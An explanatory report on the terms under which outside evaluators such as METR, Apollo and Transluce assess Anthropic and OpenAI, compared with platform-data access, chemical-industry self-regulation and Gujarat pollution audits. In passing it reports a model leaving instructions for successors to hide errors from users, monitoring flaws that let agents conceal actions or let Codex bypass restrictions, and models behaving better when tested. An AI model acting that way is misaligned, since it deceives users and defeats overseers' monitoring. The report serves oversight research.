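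The signatories wanted such conditions standardised and enforced. They cited the example of AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that the same forum had published and that METR had used for its Frontier Risk Report in May. A shared standard lets readers compare two evaluations without studying two contracts. A small evaluator can also cite it when a much larger company proposes weaker terms, though the company can still refuse.

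On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Independent evaluation was one of the Accord's four safety measures. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Reuters noted that it contained no details of how the evaluations should work. A signatory would find it awkward to refuse outside evaluation altogether, but could claim compliance while giving evaluators far less access than Altman had promised.

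### Bargaining over publication

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

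Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

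Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. In September, Amodei had made no exception for newcomers, at least as Reuters quoted him. One source said Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October, and later said the company had become more open in the negotiations.

The fear of leaks was reasonable. An evaluator that holds several competitors' secrets attracts thieves, and METR had disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But theft is mainly a reason to control devices and networks, whereas editorial control applies to what the evaluator says publicly. A company can remove a passage that contains a secret without having to approve the rest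 of the report.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October. Six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic would generally try to share architecture details where the stakes justified it, after internal approval. The six work apart from their colleagues, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see their work.

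METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR is the only evaluator with this degree of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has the lowest of three levels of access. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval.

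In September Anthropic had also announced a partnership with Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic promised embedded specialists access "comparable to an employee's", although the details were "still being worked out". In October Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

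A trial period is reasonable because a new evaluator may not know which details would help a competitor, and may never have protected such a secret. But Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. SecureBio therefore has to submit its report for approval to the company that will then decide whether to expand its access and rights. Anthropic could reduce the resulting pressure on SecureBio by saying in advance what would qualify it for the expansion, for example two reports without a leak.

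SecureBio's terms also fall short of Anthropic's own standard. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company said that evaluators of the most advanced models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Anthropic compared its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but conceded that the comparison was imperfect. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, Anthropic chose METR and designed the programme.

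### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had tried a smaller version that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions.

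On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI promised them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements differ a good deal in what they allow.

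#### Apollo Research

Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to study subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the rules and safeguards meant to control it or its successors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will assess:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
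- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first claim is hard to check from outside. OpenAI had reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Someone testing the finished model might see it hide an error, but could not tell whether training had rewarded it for doing so. Apollo will be able to examine records of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, these records include the rewards and any available reasoning, and Apollo can also question intermediate versions of the models.

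Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI must approve them. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

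Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run. Apollo can report the gap if it appears in the logs. Otherwise, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing a mistaken remark as fact. But OpenAI learns from the request that someone has mentioned the gap, and when only a few approved employees know about it, the company may be able to guess who. After the dismissal of Korbak and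 his colleagues, an engineer could reasonably worry about being identified.

#### METR

METR's first assessment will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can question versions of the model saved during the run, and study both the records of the model's attempts at tasks and the alerts from OpenAI's monitors. Within the agreed access, METR chooses what to investigate and which experiments to run, but the assessment covers only this one training run.

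OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones. METR had wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. A second assessment would test whether OpenAI's monitoring systems recognise dangerous behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the two sides had agreed to it only provisionally and that its scope was still under discussion.

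#### Transluce

Transluce is due to spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models' raw chains of thought. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts, and safety case documentation, which contains OpenAI's written arguments that its systems are safe enough.

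Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a phrase that could cover much of what an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

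Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the committee. Transluce can also go directly to the committee. This is a safeguard against a manager who wants to hide a problem from the board. It is less useful if the board supports the manager, because the procedure gives no one outside OpenAI the power to settle the dispute.

#### Goodfire

Goodfire's researchers will use the company's software to examine the inside of models, monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it would do less to help the public check the company's claims, because Goodfire would be improving the training process that an independent assessor might have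 to criticise.

### The terms beside the open letter

In the table below, "not reported" means the point is unclear from the main press coverage and from the assessors' published terms, as quoted in that coverage or by Transluce.

| Condition in the letter | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Largely met: no veto and no payment | Largely met for Transluce. Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but any payment is not reported. METR takes no payment, but its detailed publication terms are not reported. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and its payment is not reported |
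| Several evaluators with different expertise | Partly met: SecureBio and Faculty have weaker rights | Met in number and subject. Freedom to publish disagreements with one another is not reported |
| Transparency and limited redaction | Largely met: METR can dispute redactions publicly. A time limit on redaction is not reported | Partly met: Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect of redactions. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. Detailed terms for METR and Goodfire are not reported |
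| Protection from retaliation | Not reported | Not reported |
| Access like that of senior risk staff | Largely met, except for model architecture | Not met for Apollo or Transluce. METR's is narrower than it proposed. Goodfire's is "deep", without a public definition |

The row on retaliation is the most worrying. Open retaliation, such as a lawsuit over an unflattering report, would embarrass a company and may be unlikely, but a company can decline to renew a six-week pilot without giving a reason. Transluce hopes to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the details are not final. It will therefore be writing its first report while OpenAI decides how much access to give it for the second.

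### What a right to disclose restrictions can do

Suppose Transluce asks for transcripts from five training runs and OpenAI supplies three. If Transluce has the right to report the refusal, it can limit its conclusion to those three runs and name the request that OpenAI turned down. Otherwise, it might have to publish a conclusion that seems to cover all five. Readers who know about the refusal can give the report less weight, journalists or legislators can ask OpenAI about the other two runs, and the next assessor knows what to request. The right also gives OpenAI some reason to grant a reasonable request, because a refusal would be published.

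This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not reveal on their own that OpenAI had redacted something. But it helps only with material the assessor knows to request. If nobody mentions a sixth training run, Transluce can't report that OpenAI withheld it. As with METR's redacted November report on Anthropic, readers also can't tell whether the missing evidence would reveal a valuable method or a failure.

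Disclosure is an especially poor remedy for the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. If Transluce found that a similar model concealed its actions, it could tell OpenAI and the board's committee, but the public would read only about models already on sale. OpenAI can reasonably want to keep an unreleased product secret, but it could protect most of that secret by letting Transluce describe the fault without naming the model or its abilities.

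### The critics and OpenAI's reply

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), carried by Boise State Public Radio, quoted Korbak as calling Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said staff help outsiders find out what they are missing.

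Her point about Slack is strong. Documents prepared for an assessor record what a company has decided to say about its safety work. Internal messages can show who disagreed and what worried staff before anyone wrote a formal report. They also contain a lot of private and irrelevant material, so a company might reasonably offer searches on agreed subjects instead of the whole archive.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors study. It also objected to OpenAI giving each assessor different terms. Some differences make sense, because a team studying a model's internals needs different data from a team checking written tests. But evaluators who negotiate separately may each accept a restriction they could have resisted together. This is one of the better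 arguments for a common standard like AEF-1.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators and help establish best practices. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and could seek official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurances to outsiders, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

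Access may well deepen, as Transluce's plan for 2027 and the change in disclosure rights since the summer suggest. The absence of standards is a weaker defence, because the evaluators had published minimum conditions two months earlier, METR had proposed detailed terms in October, and Anthropic had already shown that a company could give METR wider access. OpenAI also knew METR well by November, so unfamiliarity couldn't justify the narrower scope. It may have had good security reasons, but its reply to NPR did not give them.

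Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them, and praised its choice of assessors. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. The Accord requires independent assessment but sets no level of access, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to comply. OpenAI would find it much harder to claim that six weeks with selected models and documents amounts to "employee-like access", especially since Transluce has said that it doesn't.

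### Who pays the evaluators

Most public financial information concerns the two nonprofits. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace.

Donations on this scale let METR pay its staff even after it publishes a report that a company dislikes, though it still depends on the developer for access. Free computing creates a more limited dependence, because the company that pays for it can influence how many experiments an evaluator runs, even if it never comments on the results. A fixed computing budget, agreed before the work starts, would reduce this influence.

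The commercial evaluators have other ties. Anthropic and Accenture both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand their capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a financial interest in the industry that Faculty will assess. It may depend less on one evaluation contract than a small nonprofit does, but it has more to lose from public doubts about AI products. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still unusual for an independent evaluator to assess a possible buyer.

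An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that it matters who selects and pays the auditor, even when the auditor has a legal role. The open letter asks for secure funding but doesn't say who should provide it. Companies could, for example, pay into a common fund and let another body assign the evaluators. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI have each chosen their own.

Evaluators are also short of staff. METR has six people working behind an information barrier at Anthropic and two planned assessments at OpenAI. If companies insist that nobody work for two of them at once, the same few organisations will have to staff each new programme with a separate team. That would make leaks less likely, but it would also make it harder for an evaluator to recognise a fault at one company that it had already seen at another.

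### First results, and the other developers

OpenAI's summer pilot is the clearest early evidence that embedded evaluators find flaws a company has missed. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bypass security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. The pilot's two researchers had only three weeks, which did not leave time to check them.

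The November agreements had produced no comparable results by early December. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January at the earliest, and Apollo did not announce a starting date. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but the work behind it began in August, two months before Anthropic announced its embedded team, so the report does not test the October terms alone.

Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord. The open letter also links to posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI as examples of company leaders calling for embedded evaluators. Google and Meta had let METR study their most capable internal models in February and March, and METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access and free model use. These are useful precedents, but an outside team that tests a model, even an internal one, doesn't necessarily see how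 the company trained it.

Whether other developers go further will also affect what evaluators can do at OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo Research has argued that companies have little commercial reason to build deep expertise in detecting scheming, so an outside body could develop it and spread the work across several developers. It added that this works only if outside assessments of training runs become normal practice rather than an arrangement with a single cooperative company.

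## Earlier cases: platform data, chemical plants and pollution audits

The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with outside evaluators in autumn 2026 are too recent to judge, but other industries have tried similar arrangements for long enough to have results. Social media companies gave researchers data and later took it away. American chemical manufacturers promised to police themselves, and the Indian state of Gujarat made polluting factories hire auditors.

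### How researchers lost access to platform data

In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University's Ad Observatory were studying political advertising on Facebook. They asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that recorded the political ads each volunteer saw. Facebook already kept a public archive of such ads, but the extension also collected information on how advertisers targeted them. Shortly before that year's presidential election, according to Flux (2021), Facebook demanded that the researchers stop using the extension and take down their results, but they carried on.

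On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts, apps and Pages and cut off their access to its APIs, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021). Edelson said this happened hours after she and her colleagues told Facebook they were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. Facebook's action also affected other research groups that relied on the project's data.

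Mike Clark, a product director at Facebook, gave the company's explanation in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (Clark, 2021). He wrote that the project had collected data by unauthorised means, and that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy obligations under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order. That order was part of a $5 billion settlement over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained data on millions of users through an academic's app. Facebook therefore had some reason to be nervous about researchers who collected data on their own.

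Facebook's explanation was weak. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had audited the extension's privacy and called the justification wrong, as Vincent reported in *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* (2021). The only "users" whose data the extension took without consent were advertisers, whose ads were already public, according to Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* (2021). Two days after the suspension, the FTC's acting head of consumer protection wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. His letter corrected Facebook's description of the order but did not entitle the researchers to get their accounts back.

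Twitter had been the easiest large platform to study. From 2021 it let approved academics download up to 10 million posts a month for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced that it would end free access to its API. Musk said that scammers and people trying to manipulate opinion were abusing the free service because they could set up huge numbers of automated accounts at no cost. That spring the company introduced paid plans, including one that cost $5,000 a month for a million posts, a tenth of what academics had been able to download for free. A small charge might well have deterred people running thousands of bots, but the academics Twitter had already vetted were not running them.

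Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists, academics and election monitors had used the tool to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture of its platforms, and that its replacement, the Meta Content Library, held more data and better suited new European rules. That may be right, but Meta limited the replacement to academic and nonprofit researchers who applied for access, so most commercial newsrooms could not use it.

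Each company had a reason for withdrawing access that had some basis in fact, but none had to show that the withdrawal was necessary, that a milder measure would have failed, or that the people losing access had an alternative.

### The European right to platform data

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, made some of this access a legal requirement. Article 40 sets out the researchers' rights and covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must contribute to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

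Researchers who want public data, such as posts and reactions to them, apply directly to the platform. They may work for a university or a nonprofit. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research and be able to keep the data secure. The platform must then provide access without undue delay.

A regulator decides whether researchers can have data that the public can't see, such as records of how a platform recommends posts. Applicants must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the Digital Services Act. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base decides, so Ireland's coordinator handles requests about Meta and X (formerly Twitter). If it approves an application, it orders the platform to provide the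 data.

The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the order, on the grounds either that it does not have the data or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on similar grounds, but OpenAI itself decides whether they apply, whereas a platform under Article 40 has to persuade a public official.

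The largest platforms had to share public data with researchers from late August 2023, but researchers could not apply for non-public data until 29 October 2025, because the European Commission first had to write detailed rules.

| Withdrawal | Wait for a legal right to public data | Wait until applications opened for non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook disables the Ad Observatory accounts, August 2021 | About 2 years | About 4 years and 3 months |
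| Twitter announces the end of free access, February 2023 | About 7 months | About 2 years and 9 months |
| Meta closes CrowdTangle, August 2024 | None, as the right already applied | About 1 year and 2 months |

Even these figures make the law look more effective than it has been. The Act did not stop Meta from closing CrowdTangle a year after the duty to share public data took effect. Applications for non-public data take months to process, so even researchers who applied on the first day could not expect data before 2026. The Act also may not help the Ad Observatory's researchers repeat their original work, because a study of American elections has to show some connection to risks in Europe.

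### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, in the first decision of its kind. The Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches: misleading users about what a blue checkmark meant, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements, and failing to give researchers the public data that the Act required. The last breach accounted for €40 million of the fine.

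Researchers could no longer collect X's public data independently, and those who applied to the company met repeated obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission had taken two years to reach its decision to fine X. X then had 90 working days, until about mid-April 2026, to respond on the advertising archive and researcher access, after which the Commission had a month to issue a final decision. By then, more than three years had passed since Twitter announced the end of free access.

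In February 2026 X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. A court challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, but it can leave researchers unsure for years how far they can rely on that decision. Researchers can also press their claims in court themselves. In February 2025 a Berlin court issued an emergency order requiring X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, public data on the German election campaign, though X contested the order.

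The fine was lower than expected, and the Commission did not base it on the revenue of Musk's wider business empire, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). It still had political consequences. It could revive tensions with Washington over free speech, according to the Associated Press' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros for breaching bloc's* (2025). Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country. A regulator with all the formal powers it needs may hesitate to use them if each fine starts a dispute between governments.

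In 2026 researchers had a legal right to both public and non-public platform data, but they still had to apply to the company for public data. X had used its control of that process to keep researchers out. A regulator decides on requests for non-public data, which removes this weakness, but the regulator can only order a platform to hand over data that someone knows to ask for.

A delay of two or three years would matter even more in AI, because developers release new models every few months. By the time a researcher regained access to a model through the courts, few people would probably still be using it.

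### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry, including companies with good safety records. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body in the United States, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. It had ten principles and six codes, which together set out more than 100 management practices. Every member had to take part.

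The codes specified what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and the chief executive signed the result, which nobody outside the company had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

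Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Some expected members to improve because they would learn from one another, adopt new values and feel ashamed to fall behind in front of other chief executives. Others expected bad performers to join for the reputation and then do little. Membership might even give them a "smoke screen" by making it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones.

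King and Lenox could test these predictions because federal law required larger plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. They collected the reports of 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They used the "reportable quantity", the amount a plant can spill before it must take emergency action. A plant's score for a year was

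E = Σ (pounds of chemical *c* released ÷ reportable quantity of *c*)

For example, the reportable quantity is 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol and one pound for the most toxic chemicals. A plant that released 5,000 pounds of the alcohol and ten pounds of one of the most toxic chemicals would score 1 + 10 = 11. King and Lenox then estimated the expected score for a plant of the same size, in the same branch of the industry and in the same year. A plant that scored above the estimate was dirtier than its peers.

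Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members did not clean up faster than non-members. In two of the four main statistical models, they improved significantly more slowly. In the other two, which compared each company or plant only with itself over time, the difference was not significant. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

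Emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the decade, but this doesn't show that Responsible Care worked. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most by drawing attention to the companies that had not joined.

The study has weaknesses. Its models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement, and it measured toxic releases, not accidents or injuries. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. That could explain why dirty companies seemed to join, but it explains less well why members failed to improve faster, unless their reporting became more honest every year.

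The nuclear industry had a more successful programme. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, with the backing of a federal regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that industry programmes may need penalties and "informed outsiders", people independent and knowledgeable enough to judge a company fairly and well.

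By 2002 the industry said it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in reforming Responsible Care. The two could do that research without an invitation because the law had already made the companies' emissions public.

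Nobody could do the same study of AI developers' safety promises. There is no public register of dangerous incidents going back ten years. Nearly all the leading American developers also signed the White House commitments in 2023, so a researcher would struggle to find similar companies that had not. King and Lenox, who studied one of the most closely measured industries in the country, warned that an investigation like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many others.

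### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Some companies do keep such promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of the plants had committed to finding and correcting their own violations, and the study examined when that commitment improved compliance and when it remained symbolic.

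Plants were more likely to follow through on a commitment to self-regulate when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

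Surveillance and threats affect a company's promise to reform differently. A company that promises because an official has just threatened it may do only enough to end the threat. If it promises freely and then expects regular inspections, it has its own reasons to act and a reason to keep going. Inspecting competitors probably matters because a careful company loses less by spending money on safety when its rivals can't secretly spend less. *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's summary of the research, quotes Short as saying that activists can also provide some of this surveillance.

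The study was observational, so regulators may have watched certain plants more closely for reasons that also affected the plants' behaviour. It still helps to explain what happened to the promises of September 2026. Amodei and Altman made theirs without an explicit legal threat, which is a good sign by Short and Toffel's account. But no regulator was checking whether the contracts matched the promises, and OpenAI's contracts fell short of Altman's pledge. Activists and journalists noticed the difference because Transluce had published its terms, but they can't watch what happens inside OpenAI in the same way.

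The finding about poor compliers counts against the hope that voluntary schemes will reform the worst companies. A developer with a good safety record may do well under a promise it wrote itself, but the developers that most need checking are also the ones whose promises deserve the least trust.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A legal duty to undergo an audit does not guarantee an honest one, even when the rules look strict. Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The state could ban auditors for false reports. If a factory submitted no audit, the state could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

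But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors often charged less for an audit than the pollution readings would have cost to take, so some evidently had not taken them. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly read them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 factories that had to be audited in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they changed four things:

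- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time and nearly twice the usual price, which was enough to pay for real measurements.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
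- In the second year they paid auditors more if their readings had been close to the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the team also repeated readings at a sample of the factories under the old system. Auditors had reported about 85% of readings there as within the legal limits, but the engineers found that only 56% were. The 29-point difference was false reporting. It was clearest for airborne particles. Auditors reported that 73% of those factories were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, whereas the engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

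The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to roughly five. Many audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution when the factory was not paying them. Duflo and colleagues could therefore rule out that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors.

The factories under the new system responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits, which gave factories slightly over the limit less to fear from an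 honest report.

A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the estimated fall in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought those readings were genuine because the same factories had long records of violations.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements, and a generous fee doesn't help much unless someone checks the auditor's work. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

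### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI developers

AI developers' audits and evaluations can have the same conflict of interest as the pollution audits in Gujarat. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, and under Illinois's new law developers will hire their own auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a legal duty, professional qualifications and the threat of a ban may not be enough to make audits reliable when the audited company picks the auditor. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess, but a company can still choose a different evaluator next time.

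AI evaluators also have more reason to protect their reputations than the Gujarat auditors had. A factory owner wanted a cheap form to file with the state, and nobody else was likely to read it, whereas METR's reports have many outside readers. This makes AI evaluators unlikely to invent results, but it does less to stop them from softening their wording, which was a risk in the Hugging Face inquiry.

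The re-checks are much harder to copy for AI. Two competent engineers who sample the same factory outlet should get similar readings, and the law sets a limit for each pollutant. Most kinds of dangerous behaviour by AI models have no agreed unit of measurement and no legal limit. One evaluator may use a set of invented office tasks to measure how often a model deceives its users, and another may use long conversations. They can reach different answers without either making a mistake.

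An honest evaluator can also easily miss a rare behaviour by chance, so a second team's finding it is weak evidence that the first was dishonest. Pollution readings vary by chance too, but Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 from auditors' reports, enough to reveal the suspicious cluster just below the limit. METR, by contrast, has published 15 evaluation reports in three and a half years.

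A factory manager could also run the filters only on the day of the audit, because auditors arranged their visits in advance. Unannounced visits solve this problem. But an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and a surprise visit to the developer's offices would not prevent that.

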